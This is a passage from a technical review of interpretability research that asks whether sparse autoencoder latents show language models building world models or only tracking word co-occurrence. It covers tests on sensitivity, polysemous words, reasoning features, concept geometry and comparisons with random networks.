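For dictionaries trained on Gemma 2 2B, average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 with 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 with a million. These averages are high, but some latents did badly. In one of the million-latent dictionaries, 1,347 of the latents tested had an auto-interpretability score of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 were active on at most half of the new passages, and 23 on at most a fifth. GPT-4.1-mini doesn't seem to have caused these failures. Human annotators, who did not know where each passage came from, rated 79% of the passages that had failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from its real examples. They gave the same rating to 83% of further real examples.

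The decline in larger dictionaries may be related to how they divide up concepts. An SAE with latents for both "mathematics" and "algebra" can reduce its sparsity penalty by leaving the mathematics latent inactive on algebra, a problem that researchers call feature absorption. The label "mathematics" then doesn't show that the latent excludes algebra.

I would not read much into the high averages, for two reasons.

 

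Tian and colleagues excluded latents that were rarely active and latents that became inactive on more than 10% of their own example passages when these were cut to about 20 tokens. Together these filters removed 51% of latents from the smaller dictionaries and 79% from the largest. The second filter removes latents that need a long context, which are the ones least like word detectors. A word detector would also score almost perfectly on sensitivity, because if a latent's examples all mention watermelons, the new passages will too. Low sensitivity is more informative, since a latent that stays inactive on passages people can't tell from its usual ones is not tracking the concept in its label.

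### How many latents respond to a single token

Estimates of how many latents are tied to single tokens differ greatly, even for the same set of GPT-2 dictionaries, because researchers have counted different things.

In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) applied a strict definition of single-token features to 3.9 million latents from six models. One whole word, with its variants, had to make up at least 60% of the 20 tokens on which a latent was most active, and the next-highest activation could be at most 70% of the highest. In GPT-2 small, 364 of the 294,912 latents qualified (0.12%), 91% of them in the first layer. The paper reports 1.48% because it divides the count from all twelve layers by the number of latents in one layer. The loosest thresholds give 7,171 latents, which is 2.4% of the total, or 29% by the paper's method.

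These counts probably underestimate the number of word detectors. A latent that was equally active on every occurrence of "bridge" could fail the rule about the highest activation, and a latent for a short list of unrelated words would fail the rule about one word filling most places.

By contrast, *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) reports that a single token shown on its own was enough to activate 76% of latents in the eighth layer of GPT-2. The share of word detectors is lower than this, because a latent for a concept can also respond to a single token, as a latent for France might to "Paris". The other 24% can't be detectors of single tokens, and some latents did not respond to any of the 212,000 most common sequences of up to six tokens. On inspection, these seemed to respond more to meaning. They are the best candidates for something beyond a word detector, although a word counter that needs a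 long passage to reach its threshold would also not respond to such short sequences.

### One word with two meanings

A more direct test keeps the word the same and changes its meaning. In *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) collected 1,112 pairs of short contexts that share a word. In half of the pairs, the word has the same meaning in both, as in an open "space" in the jungle and the "space" between someone's teeth. In the other half, its meaning differs, as when one context is about astronauts walking in outer "space". They checked whether the same latent was most active on the shared word in both contexts.

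A word detector would activate the same latent whatever the word meant, so it would be right about all the pairs with one meaning, wrong about all the others, and score 50% overall. The SAEs trained on GPT-2 small separated many of the meanings. When "space" meant outer space, the most active latent's direction favoured output tokens such as "flight", "shuttle" and "gravity". When it meant the gap between teeth, the direction favoured "Layout", "occupied" and "vacated". Separation improved from about the sixth layer onwards, and was better in the output of attention, which brings in information from other words, than in that of the MLP. We should expect this if the model works out the meaning from context.

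A good dictionary must use different latents for different meanings and the same latent when the meaning stays the same. Minegishi and colleagues found that an SAE with random activity separates meanings as well as possible, because its most active latent is rarely the same twice. The attention output did worse at keeping the same latent for the same meaning. Some results are also odd. For "ball" in the sense of a formal dance, the favoured tokens were "oons", "istics" and "oon", which look like ways to finish "balloons" and "ballistics". The test also uses only the most active latent, which may be unrelated to the word's meaning.

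The test rules out latents that ignore context, but even a perfect score wouldn't show that a latent responds to more than nearby words. "Astronauts" and "outer" appear near one use of "space" and "teeth" appears near the other, so a latent could separate the two uses from those words alone.

### Adding words to unrelated text

Features that respond to particular words are especially easy to mislabel as features for abstract activities. Several research groups have reported "reasoning features", which they found by comparing a model's activations on worked solutions with its activations on other text. Worked solutions contain a lot of reasoning, but they also use words like "wait", "but" and "let" often, so a feature found this way may respond to those words rather than to the reasoning.

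Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tried to separate the effect of meaning from that of particular words. For each combination of model, layer and dataset, they picked the 100 features that best distinguished reasoning text from ordinary web text. They then inserted a few of the tokens that most strongly activated each feature into the web text. In the simplest version, they added three tokens at the start, scattered them through the passage or replaced random words with them.

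Between 45% and 90% of the latents became measurably more active, depending on the combination. This range includes effects as small as a fifth of a standard deviation and counts the best result from several ways of inserting tokens. For the Gemma 3 models and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, between 23% and 66% of latents showed a large effect, meaning at least 0.8 standard deviations. A word detector would produce this result, but a latent that responded to reasoning and treated "therefore" as evidence of it might too. The experiment shows that words can be enough to raise activation, but it doesn't rule out other influences.

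The researchers then examined 248 latents that had not responded to inserted tokens. Google's language model Gemini 3 Pro guessed what each one responded to and wrote two kinds of counterexample. One was text without reasoning that activated the latent to more than half of its previous maximum. The other was a paraphrase of a worked solution that kept the reasoning but brought activation below 5% of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds for each latent and classified none of the 248 as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or to formal phrases such as "We are given".

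These latents can be explained as detectors of phrases and style, though not of single words. The test was strict, since a few counterexamples could disqualify a latent, and the same language model both wrote the counterexamples and judged the latents. Even so, it is hard to label a latent "reasoning" when its activation almost disappears after someone rewords the solution.

The model may still have a representation of reasoning. Ma and colleagues point out that an SAE could miss it because of the sparsity penalty. Suppose that a word like "wait" contributes to the activation along one direction, while reasoning is spread over many others because the same argument can take many forms. If all the directions are perpendicular, the penalty reduces the size of each latent's value by λ/2, and sets values smaller than λ/2 to zero.

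Suppose the contribution from "wait" has size 1, the reasoning also has size 1 but is spread over 400 directions, and λ = 0.2. The latent for "wait" keeps a value of 0.9. The reasoning's component along each of its 400 directions is typically only 0.05, so about 95% of these components go to zero, and only about 1% of the reasoning's squared length survives. The model would have a rich representation of reasoning, but the dictionary would show little more than a latent for "wait". Real SAEs learn their directions and may do better than this idealised one, but the calculation shows why failing to find a latent for something is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it.

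### Changing one word

In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) searched for the single-token change that would most disturb the latents. (This is a different group from the one that defined world models.) They took short texts, mostly 5 to 30 tokens long, added "The previous sentence is about" to the end of each, and recorded the latents at the end of the result. A search algorithm then tried replacing each token of the original text in turn, or adding a new one.

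In a dictionary of 131,000 latents for Gemma 2 9B, changing one token often left only 20% to 30% of the most active latents in place. The researchers could also switch off about 90% of the individual latents they targeted. To check whether the model's own activations had changed as much, they trained probes to detect broad properties, such as whether a request was harmful or a review was positive. Across three models and four datasets, the change raised the probes' miss rate by at most 4.5 percentage points.

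Li and colleagues conclude that the latents are fragile while the model's representation is stable. The comparison is a little unfair, because a probe for "harmful" captures much less detail than a list of active latents. Replacing one word in a ten-word headline can change its subject completely and still leave it a business headline. The active latents ought to change in that case, even if a probe for business headlines gives the same result.

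The researchers always recorded the latents on the same final word, "about", so a detector of the current token would have given the same value for every text and can't explain these results. The latents must carry information from earlier in the passage, but that information could still be about particular words. If a latent counted certain words and gave one of them a heavy weight, changing that word could easily switch the latent off.

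Synonyms are a fairer test of meaning, since they change the word and mostly keep the sense. When GPT-4.1-mini replaced one word in each text with a synonym, the overlap between the most active latents before and after fell to between 66% and 73%. Latents that responded only to meaning should have changed less than that. None of the individual latents that the researchers tried to switch on or off with synonyms did so. This is only weak evidence that those latents respond to meaning, because the ones they tried to switch off were the most active, which may include some that are active on almost any text, and the ones they tried to switch on may include dead latents.

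### Activity is not use

All of these experiments change the input and measure how the latents respond. The language model computes its answer the same way whether or not anyone runs an SAE on its activations, so a latent could respond to the bridge in every language and every photograph even if its direction had no effect on later layers. How active a latent is also doesn't reliably indicate how much it influences the answer. When Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Sonnet complete a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, only three of the ten most active latents were among the ten whose removal affected the answer most. The latent for California did affect the answer, but ranked 97th by activity.

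## How features are arranged: maps of the world or traces of word co-occurrence

A list of concepts, however long, doesn't show how the concepts are related. The obvious place to look for those relations is the arrangement of the directions in the autoencoder's dictionary. Researchers have found a lot of structure there and in the model's activations, including neighbourhoods, circles and rough maps. But we would expect much of this structure from any system that tracks which words occur near each other.

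### Measuring closeness

The usual measure of closeness between two latents is the cosine similarity of their decoder directions:

$$\cos(\mathbf{d}_i,\mathbf{d}_j)=\frac{\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{d}_j}{\|\mathbf{d}_i\|\,\|\mathbf{d}_j\|}$$

The cosine between two directions is 1 when they are the same, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. For two random directions in 4,096 dimensions, it is typically within about 0.02 of zero, so a cosine of 0.2 is much larger than expected by chance.

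Templeton and colleagues used this measure to examine which latents lie near each other in Claude 3 Sonnet. Close to the Golden Gate Bridge latent they found latents for Alcatraz and the Presidio, and further away ones for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite. This arrangement could reflect geography or word co-occurrence, since a guidebook that describes the bridge is also more likely to mention Alcatraz than Yosemite.

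Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) measured this pattern in *The Geometry of Concepts*. (This is a different group from the Li and colleagues who defined world models and the Li and colleagues who changed single tokens.) They ran 50,000 documents through Gemma 2 2B and recorded which of a dictionary's 16,000 latents were active in the same stretch of 256 tokens. They grouped the latents by how often they were active together, then again by cosine similarity alone. The agreement between the two groupings was 954 standard deviations above chance. When they split the latents into two groups, one was active mostly on code and mathematics and the other on English prose.

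The 954 standard deviations rule out a fluke, but they don't measure how strong the match is. More importantly, the statistical explanation predicts this match between the closeness of features and their co-occurrence. Interference may also produce some of the match, since an activation along one direction tends to activate latents with similar directions.

More specific relations should appear as parallelograms. If the model represents "capital of" as a direction, the step from Austria to Vienna should be the same as the step from Switzerland to Bern. Li, Michaud and colleagues searched the dictionary for these shapes and found mostly noise. In the model's early activations, they traced part of the problem to word length, the largest source of variation between pairs of words. "Switzerland" is much longer than the other three names, which distorts the parallelogram. The shapes became much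 clearer after they removed such irrelevant differences with linear discriminant analysis, which finds the directions that best separate labelled groups. However, the method used the labels, so some improvement was almost guaranteed.

### Circles, timelines and maps

Searching for circles has been more productive. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) grouped latents by the cosine similarity of their dictionary directions, rebuilt activations from one group at a time, and looked at the directions in which the rebuilt activations varied most. In GPT-2, they found one group that placed the days of the week in order around a circle, and others that did the same for the months and for the years of the twentieth century. They also found circles for days and months in Mistral 7B.

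They also wanted to exclude shapes that combine several separate features. A shape failed their test if it split into two independent quantities, as latitude and longitude might, or into alternatives that never occur together, such as breeds of dog. Their three circles in GPT-2 ranked 9th, 15th and 28th out of 1,000 groups on a score based on this test. They could interpret few of the other high-ranking groups, and did not know whether such shapes are rare or hard to recognise.

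In earlier work without SAEs, Gurnee and Tegmark reported in 2023 that linear probes could read the latitude and longitude of places, and the dates of historical events, from a language model's activations. It is natural to call such a map a world model. This result also led to the warning by Li, Viégas and Wattenberg that such a map may come from word counts.

### How a table of word counts yields a circle

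Word-embedding methods such as word2vec give each word a vector and learn only from how often pairs of words occur near each other. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, worked out what shapes this should produce. They start from a table that compares how often words *i* and *j* occur together, *P*ᵢⱼ, with how often they would do so by chance, *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ:

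$$M_{ij}=\frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)}$$

An entry is zero when two words occur together exactly as often as they would by chance. If the vectors have enough dimensions, training makes their dot products approximately reproduce this table.

We can do this by hand for four months, with invented counts. Suppose that a month's name occurs near another mention of itself three times as often as chance predicts, near a month three months away exactly as often, and near the month six months away a third as often. The formula turns these into 1, 0 and −1:

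| | January | April | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **January** | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| **April** | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **July** | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **October** | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

The vectors January = (1, 0), April = (0, 1), July = (−1, 0) and October = (0, −1) have exactly these dot products, and the only other solutions are rotations or reflections of this one. The months lie on a circle in calendar order, even though the table contains only counts.

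The same thing happens with all twelve months if each entry depends only on the gap *d* between two months, so that January and February have the same entry as November and December. Call that entry *C*(*d*). The coordinates of month *m* are then pairs of waves, cos(2π*km*/12) and sin(2π*km*/12), and the squared size of each pair is proportional to

$$\lambda_k=\sum_{d=0}^{11} C(d)\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k d}{12}\right)$$

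The wave with *k* = 1 completes one cycle a year and places the months 30 degrees apart on a circle. If co-occurrence falls off smoothly as the gap between months grows, this slowest wave is the largest, so it dominates any plot.

Real text comes close to this. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, measured the co-occurrence table for the names of months in 17 million tokens of Wikipedia. The gap between two months alone accounted for 87% of the variation in the entries, and the median step around the resulting circle was 31 degrees, compared with 30 if the months were evenly spaced.

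Karkada and colleagues extend the argument to things that don't form a cycle, such as years and places. For years, the calculation gives an open, rippled curve. For places that occur together less often the further apart they are, it gives components that vary slowly across the map. The researchers found roughly this pattern for the 48 contiguous US states, in both word vectors and a language model's activations. A weighted sum of a few of these components can approximate latitude or longitude, so a linear probe should succeed on any vectors that follow such co-occurrence counts. This makes Gurnee and Tegmark's maps much less surprising.

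Karkada and colleagues tested whether the circle of months comes mainly from text that lists the months in order, such as calendars and dates. They deleted every month-month entry from a co-occurrence table for the 25,000 most common words in English Wikipedia. The vectors still put the months in order around a circle (they left out "May", which has other meanings), because other words also carried information about the seasons. For example, "ski" occurs more with "December" than with "August", while "beach" occurs more with "August". A handful of such seasonal words was enough to recover the order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" did not help.

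The circle reflects the year because the seasons affect what people write, but it is not evidence that a network has learned anything beyond word co-occurrence counts.

The evidence is weaker for more unusual maps. Berdnikov and Liokumovich found in 2026 that language models arrange 188 stars and constellations on a sphere. When Storan and colleagues reanalysed the activations of one of these models, Mistral Large 2, the objects' positions matched the real sky with an average cosine of 0.92, against 0.12 when they shuffled the objects. Word counts from astronomy books gave a weaker match of 0.55, against 0.22 for shuffled objects. But they used only the four books, out of 24, whose counts already correlated with positions in the sky. About one book in 24 would have passed their test by chance, so four is more than chance predicts, but selecting them makes the match look stronger than it is.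 The Wikipedia text, 130 times as long as the four books together, showed no trace of the sphere. A language model could therefore have learned the layout of the sky from word counts in stargazing guides, but nobody has shown that one did.

The theorems are about word vectors, and applying them to language models relies on the observed resemblance between the two. Karkada and colleagues also observed that when a prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, the arrangement of the months becomes more circular from layer to layer. A fixed table of co-occurrence counts doesn't account for this change. The model must be using the context, and the theory doesn't yet explain how.

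### What a dictionary does to a curve

An SAE has to describe a circle using straight directions. Four latents, pointing both ways along two axes, can be combined to reconstruct any point on the circle. (Each axis needs two because latent values can't be negative.) Twelve latents, one per month, can also do this, and the sparsity penalty favours them because their values add up to less. On a circle of radius 1, the four-latent dictionary represents a month at 30 degrees with values of 0.87 and 0.5, which total 1.37, while that month's own latent needs a value of only 1. So training tends to divide the circle among separate latents whether or not the model treats the year as continuous.

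Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied this on real activations in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (a manifold here is a curve or curved surface on which a concept's values lie). They call the first solution capture and the second tiling. They trained five kinds of SAE on one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, and the SAEs did neither cleanly. Rebuilding a curve took many more latents than the curve had dimensions, and the latents overlapped. On the curve for years, for example, some latents responded to the last digit and were active once every ten years, while others responded to the decade.

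Closeness between decoder directions is an unreliable measure of relatedness, since latents that cover different parts of one curve need not point in similar directions. Bhalla and colleagues took the top three latents each for colours, weekdays and temperatures, and tested whether various measures would sort the nine into the right groups. Cosine similarity failed. Measures of how the latents are active together worked much better, partly because two latents for different stretches of the same curve are hardly ever active at once, and this exclusion is a sign that they belong together. The test used only nine latents, and Engels and colleagues did find the weekday circle by cosine similarity. Still, a map drawn from decoder directions can miss relations that the activations contain.

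Bhalla and colleagues suggest that some of the known failings of SAEs follow from this. For instance, two training runs may divide the same curve at different points and produce different latents, although the model's representation is the same.

### Shapes that the model computes with

Co-occurrence can explain why "August" has a certain position on a circle, but not how a later layer computes something from that position. A model can have the circle without the computation, as GPT-2 does. Engels and colleagues gave it 49 prompts like "Two days from Monday is" and 144 similar ones about months. It got 8 of the day prompts and 10 of the month prompts right, about what guessing would achieve. Mistral 7B got 31 and 125 right, and Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143.

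For the two larger models, the researchers tested whether the circle affected the answer. They replaced the activation at the token "Monday" with the average over all the prompts, plus the point on the circle for another day. The only information left about the day was its position in a plane. In the early layers, this moved the answer towards the new day almost as much as replacing the entire activation did. A plane taken from the SAE's group of latents worked nearly as well as one fitted with labels. The researchers also tried points inside and outside the circle, and found that Mistral's answer depended mainly on the angle.

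So these models do read the day from the circle. Small networks trained on modular addition also add by moving around a circle, but Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B, a close relative of one of the models that Engels and colleagues used, uses ordinary addition instead. Asked what month is six months after August, the model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February.

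The evidence comes from interchange interventions, which copy an internal value from one prompt into another. Feucht and colleagues located the result of the addition in a small set of directions at layer 18. When they copied it from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they copied it from the question about August into an unrelated sum, the model tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114. Counting answers like 114, the model gave the predicted sum in over 60% of cases. Questions whose sums were 3 and 15 both have the answer "March", but the values copied from them into a sum produced different numbers. If the model had added by going around a circle of twelve, those numbers would have been the same. At the last token, where the model produces its answer, a circle of months appeared only around layers 22 to 25, after the addition.

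The model adds using circles that represent decimal numbers and repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. It uses the same circles for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums. Just 28 neurons do most of the computation at that layer, and removing them cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%.

This changes what the month circle is evidence for, because the model's knowledge of calendar order is in the conversions between month names and numbers, and examining the circle would not have revealed it. The model uses that knowledge to treat August as the eighth month and 14 as February. Feucht and colleagues did not work out how the model converts the sum back into a month, and they studied only one model and only questions that involve adding forwards.

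The clearest case of a model computing with a shape is in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025), which studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break a line in fixed-width text. Because the model receives tokens rather than letters, it has to add up the lengths of the tokens on the current line. It also has to infer the line width from earlier lines and judge whether the next word will fit. It does this well by the third line for widths from 15 to 150 characters.

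Ten latents in a dictionary of 10 million respond to the number of characters so far in the current line, each over its own range, such as 35 to 55. The researchers averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages form a twisting curve that lies almost entirely within six dimensions. Removing those six dimensions seriously harmed only the model's prediction of line breaks. In a prompt whose last line was 42 characters long, replacing the average activation for 42 with the average for another count changed whether the model broke the line.

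The model uses the shape of this curve to compare the character count with the line width. Width has a similar curve, and certain attention heads (units of the attention step) rotate one curve to line it up with the other. In a simplified version, both lie on a unit circle at 2 degrees per character, so a count of 42 is at 84 degrees and a width of 50 is at 100 degrees. A head that rotates the count by 16 degrees lines the two up whenever exactly 8 characters remain, and their dot product reaches its maximum of 1. When 20 characters remain, the dot product is still 0.91, so one head gives only a rough estimate. The model combines several heads with different offsets to get a more precise one. It then represents the characters remaining and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions, so that a linear boundary separates words that fit from words that don't.

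No table of word pairs contains this count, since the same word can occur anywhere on a line. The relations among the internal states match relations among the quantities, and the model uses this match to get its answer, as steps 4 and 5 require. The dictionary helped Gurnee and colleagues find the mechanism, as they had made little progress with probes before they looked at the latents. But the ten latents describe the curve only in pieces, and the rotation became clear once the researchers studied the curve as a whole. Automatic labels may not help much with that. T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* reports that open models have similar latents, but that the automatic labels for them often miss their role in counting.

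This case is good evidence that a language model can build a structured internal model and compute with it. It is much weaker evidence that a language model does the same for cities or seasons, because the case concerns the layout of a page, which is part of the text itself.

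## Comparisons with random networks and random dictionaries

An auto-interpretability score of 0.9 means little unless we know what an untrained network would score. Researchers make this kind of comparison with a null model, in which they repeat the experiment after removing the thing they want to detect. If the result stays the same, it wasn't evidence for that thing.

Researchers can remove learning from either the language model or the sparse autoencoder (SAE). Giving the language model random weights tests whether the latents depend on anything the model learned (step 2 of the argument from latents to a world model). Keeping the trained language model but fixing parts of the SAE at random values tests whether the scores depend on what the SAE learned. The two tests can give different results, since an SAE might learn a poor dictionary for a model with a rich internal structure.

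### A one-layer model with shuffled weights

Bricken and colleagues randomly shuffled the entries within each weight matrix of their trained one-layer model. The shuffled model has the same individual weights as the original, so any difference between the dictionaries learned from the two models must come from how training arranged those weights.

The shuffled model's dictionary contained many latents for single tokens, such as "span", "file", "nature" and the full stop. Others were active on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable kinds of text, such as computer code, and the researchers couldn't interpret them in a way that made much sense. They concluded that training creates richer structure in the activations than the distribution of tokens alone would.

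However, the automated score, for which Claude 2 wrote the descriptions and made the predictions, had a higher median for the shuffled model than for the trained one. This is because the shuffled model had more single-token latents, which are very easy to predict, and even the weakest activations of these latents were on the same token. Among the other latents, the trained model scored higher, and the shuffled model scored about as badly as individual neurons.

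People who scored the latents by hand gave the trained model higher scores, but the scoring system partly guaranteed this. Up to 3 of the 14 points depended on whether the output tokens that a latent promotes fit its interpretation, and a network with shuffled weights promotes tokens roughly at random. The same problem affected a test in which Claude guessed which tokens a latent promotes. Its median accuracy was 74% for the trained model and 50%, or chance, for the shuffled one. The 74% accuracy is good evidence that the trained model's latents have sensible effects, but a network that outputs noise could not have scored above chance on this test.

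### Random versions of larger models

A model with only one layer can't build much on top of its tokens, so the comparison is more interesting in deeper models. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the residual stream at many layers of each model, in five versions. (An embedding is the list of numbers that a token starts with, before the first layer.)

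| Version | What the researchers did |
|---|---|
| Trained | Used the model as released |
| Step 0 | Used the model's weights from before any training |
| Re-randomised, including embeddings | Replaced all weights with Gaussian noise that had the same mean and variance as each trained matrix |
| Re-randomised, excluding embeddings | Did the same, but kept the trained embeddings and the weights that produce the final probabilities |
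| Noise control | Kept the trained weights, but gave every token a new random embedding each time it occurred |

The re-randomised versions keep the overall size of the trained weights, which affects how activations grow from layer to layer. The weights at step 0 can have a very different size. In the noise control, the word "bridge" starts as a different list of numbers each time it appears, so a latent has no consistent signal to respond to.

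The language model Llama 3.1 70B wrote descriptions of 100 latents from each SAE. For each latent, it then read passages with some tokens marked and judged whether those were the tokens that activate the latent. The score is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen correct marking above a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

In the largest model, the results for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control was near chance. The random versions did worse in the smallest models, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. Heap and colleagues consider this consistent with the earlier one-layer result, in which they say automated scores separated the trained and random networks. But Bricken and colleagues had reported a higher median for the random network on scores based on activations.

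Explained variance was also broadly similar in the trained and random versions. Loss recovered isn't useful for this comparison, because a random network predicts text very badly with or without an SAE.

The interpretability score was also insensitive to the SAE's quality. On the one-billion-parameter model, deliberately tiny SAEs, with only two latents per dimension and four active at a time, did clearly worse than full-size SAEs on explained variance and loss recovered but had similar interpretability scores.

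The random networks' high scores come from latents that detect particular words, as the text that activates them shows. In the step-0 version of the largest model, one latent in layer 12 was active on "trainers" in passages about tennis coaches, medical simulators and Asics shoes. A latent in a re-randomised version was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Given the word, a language model can predict such a latent's activations almost perfectly.

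### Token entropy

Heap and colleagues therefore measured how many different tokens each latent responds to. They took the passages that activate a latent most strongly and calculated the share of its total activation that falls on each token *v*. If that share is *p*(*v*), the latent's token entropy is

$$H = -\sum_v p(v)\log p(v)$$

A latent that is active only on "trainers" has an entropy of 0. One that divides its activation equally among eight tokens has an entropy of log 8, or about 2.1 with natural logarithms.

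In the trained models, average entropy rose from the early layers to the later ones, as we would expect if later layers represent more abstract things. Entropy tended to be lower in the random models, and their latents did not become more complex with depth. The noise control had high entropy throughout because nothing tied its latents to particular tokens, so high entropy alone is not evidence of learning.

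Entropy and interpretability together separate the versions much better. In the random versions of the largest model, the more tokens a latent responded to, the worse its description fitted. In the noise control, latents had high entropy and low scores. Only the trained model had latents with both high entropy and high scores, meaning that they respond to many tokens that share something a description can capture.

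This is fairly strong evidence that training produces kinds of latents that random networks lack. It's weaker evidence of abstraction, and Heap and colleagues don't present entropy as a direct measure of abstraction. A latent for a list of related words, such as the names of the months, could score highly on both measures, as could a word counter with a clear theme.

### How a random network preserves sparse structure

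It may seem odd that a network with random weights has interpretable latents at all. One explanation is that the structure is already in the input and random weights don't destroy it. Suppose that an input is a sum of a few directions from a large set. We can write it as **x** = *D***z**, where the columns of *D* are the directions and **z** lists how strongly each one is present, with most entries at zero. Multiplying by a weight matrix *W* gives

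$$W\mathbf{x} = (WD)\,\mathbf{z}$$

The directions have changed from *D* to *WD*, but the sparse list **z** is the same. For example, a matrix with rows (0, −2) and (1, 1) turns the direction (1, 0) into (0, 1) and the direction (−0.5, 0.87) into (−1.74, 0.37). An input that contains only one of the original directions gives an output that contains only the corresponding new one, and an SAE can be trained to find the new directions.

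Text is extremely sparse in this sense, since each position holds exactly one of tens of thousands of tokens. The residual stream also helps, because the token's original embedding is still part of the sum at the last layer.

Real layers contain non-linear steps too, so Heap and colleagues passed artificial data through a small random MLP. In an example with three sparse features in two dimensions, the output still looked like superposition, and the separate directions were slightly clearer than in the input.

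That suggests another explanation, which is that random networks create some sparse structure themselves. The researchers tested this by comparing Gaussian noise with data built from 512 artificial features in 256 dimensions, with about five features present at a time. At the same level of explained variance, SAEs could describe the artificial data much more sparsely than the noise. The difference was much smaller after both had passed through a random MLP, which suggests that the MLP's output is fairly sparse whatever its input.

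Heap and colleagues leave open which explanation matters more. The noise control gives some reason to think the interpretable latents come from the tokens. In that control, activations passed through a full-size network, but the tokens had no consistent embeddings, and the scores fell to near chance. Sparse structure that a network creates from noise might make activations easier to reconstruct without making the latents easier to describe.

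### Other comparisons with random networks

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in GPT-2, where SAEs trained on a random network could also get high automated scores. They call the comparison a dead-salmon control, after a brain-scanning study that found apparent activity in a dead salmon.

They then used a measure that did distinguish the trained network from the random one. They trained 96 SAEs from different random starting points on the same activations and checked whether each latent's direction reappeared in the other runs, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. For the trained GPT-2, about 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. The reproducible share was much smaller for the random GPT-2, and this held over a wide range of cosine thresholds.

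The collapse is slightly surprising if random networks mostly produce word detectors, since every run uses the same words. It may have happened because GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and each dictionary had only 16,384 latents, so different runs could have learned to detect different tokens or combinations of tokens.

*Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (Farnik, Lawson et al., 2025), which shares several authors with the Pythia comparison, looked at the connections between latents instead. The researchers trained one SAE on the input to an MLP and another on its output, then calculated how much a small change in each active input latent would change each active output latent. With 32 latents active in each SAE, each token has 1,024 possible connections.

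Strong connections between latents were rarer in trained Pythia models than in re-randomised ones. The difference was fairly small for ordinary SAEs and much larger for SAEs trained to have few strong connections. In the trained model, the connection calculated for a small change almost exactly predicted the effect of a large change for 97.7% of pairs. Farnik and colleagues call the comparison with random networks preliminary, but it is more relevant to a world model than an interpretability score is, because it concerns how the network turns one set of latents into another.

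A method without SAEs gave a much clearer difference between trained and random networks. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) describes a search for features in the raw entries of activations. None of the 175 features tested reached the required score of 0.75 in randomly initialised versions of Qwen 3.5-4B and Gemma 3-4B, and 11 did in a randomly initialised Mistral 7B. A search without labels found one candidate in the random Mistral, for the tokens "widely", "itched", "installed", "EqualTo" and "adding", which have nothing obvious in common. The result probably differs from the Pythia one because this method required semantic coherence, whereas the automated score gives full credit to a latent that only detects "trainers".

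### Random directions in the sparse autoencoder

In the SAE experiments above, the researchers randomised the language model and let the SAE learn freely. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, did the opposite. Besides a test on artificial data, they trained SAEs on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 latents of which about 160 were active at a time in the main comparison. They compared normal SAEs with three baselines:

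- In the *frozen decoder*, each latent's direction stays at its random starting value, and only the encoder learns.
- In the *frozen encoder*, each latent computes a random weighted sum of the activation. Training adjusts only the threshold above which the latent is active and its direction in the decoder.
- In the *soft-frozen decoder*, each direction can move during training, as long as its cosine with its random starting value stays at 0.8 or higher.

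In the paper's summary, the baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing.

For the interpretability score, GPT-4o-mini judged 100 passages per latent, half of which activated that latent. Some descriptions for the baselines sound abstract, such as "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals". In the probing test, researchers pick the latent whose activity differs most between texts with and without some property, such as a topic or language. They then measure how well a classifier can detect the property from that latent alone, where guessing would score 0.5.

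The causal editing test, RAVEL, measures whether researchers can change one fact about a thing without changing others. For example, a language model can output that Paris is in France and that people there speak French. To change only the country, the researchers use the SAE to encode the model's activations at "Paris" and "Tokyo". They train a mask that selects some latents, copy the values of those latents from "Tokyo" to "Paris", decode the result and put it back into the model. The edit works if the model then outputs Japan as the country for Paris but still outputs French as the language. The final score averages one score for changing the target fact and one for leaving the others alone.

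This is an interchange intervention, so it comes closer than the other two measures to testing what the model uses. But researchers train the mask to pick out whichever of tens of thousands of latents make the intervention succeed, so a good score can come from a useful combination of latents even if no single one represents "country".

### How well the random dictionaries really did

No single baseline achieved all the scores in the summary. The probing score of 0.69 belongs to the frozen decoder, and the editing score of 0.73 to the soft-frozen one. These are the full results for one common type of SAE:

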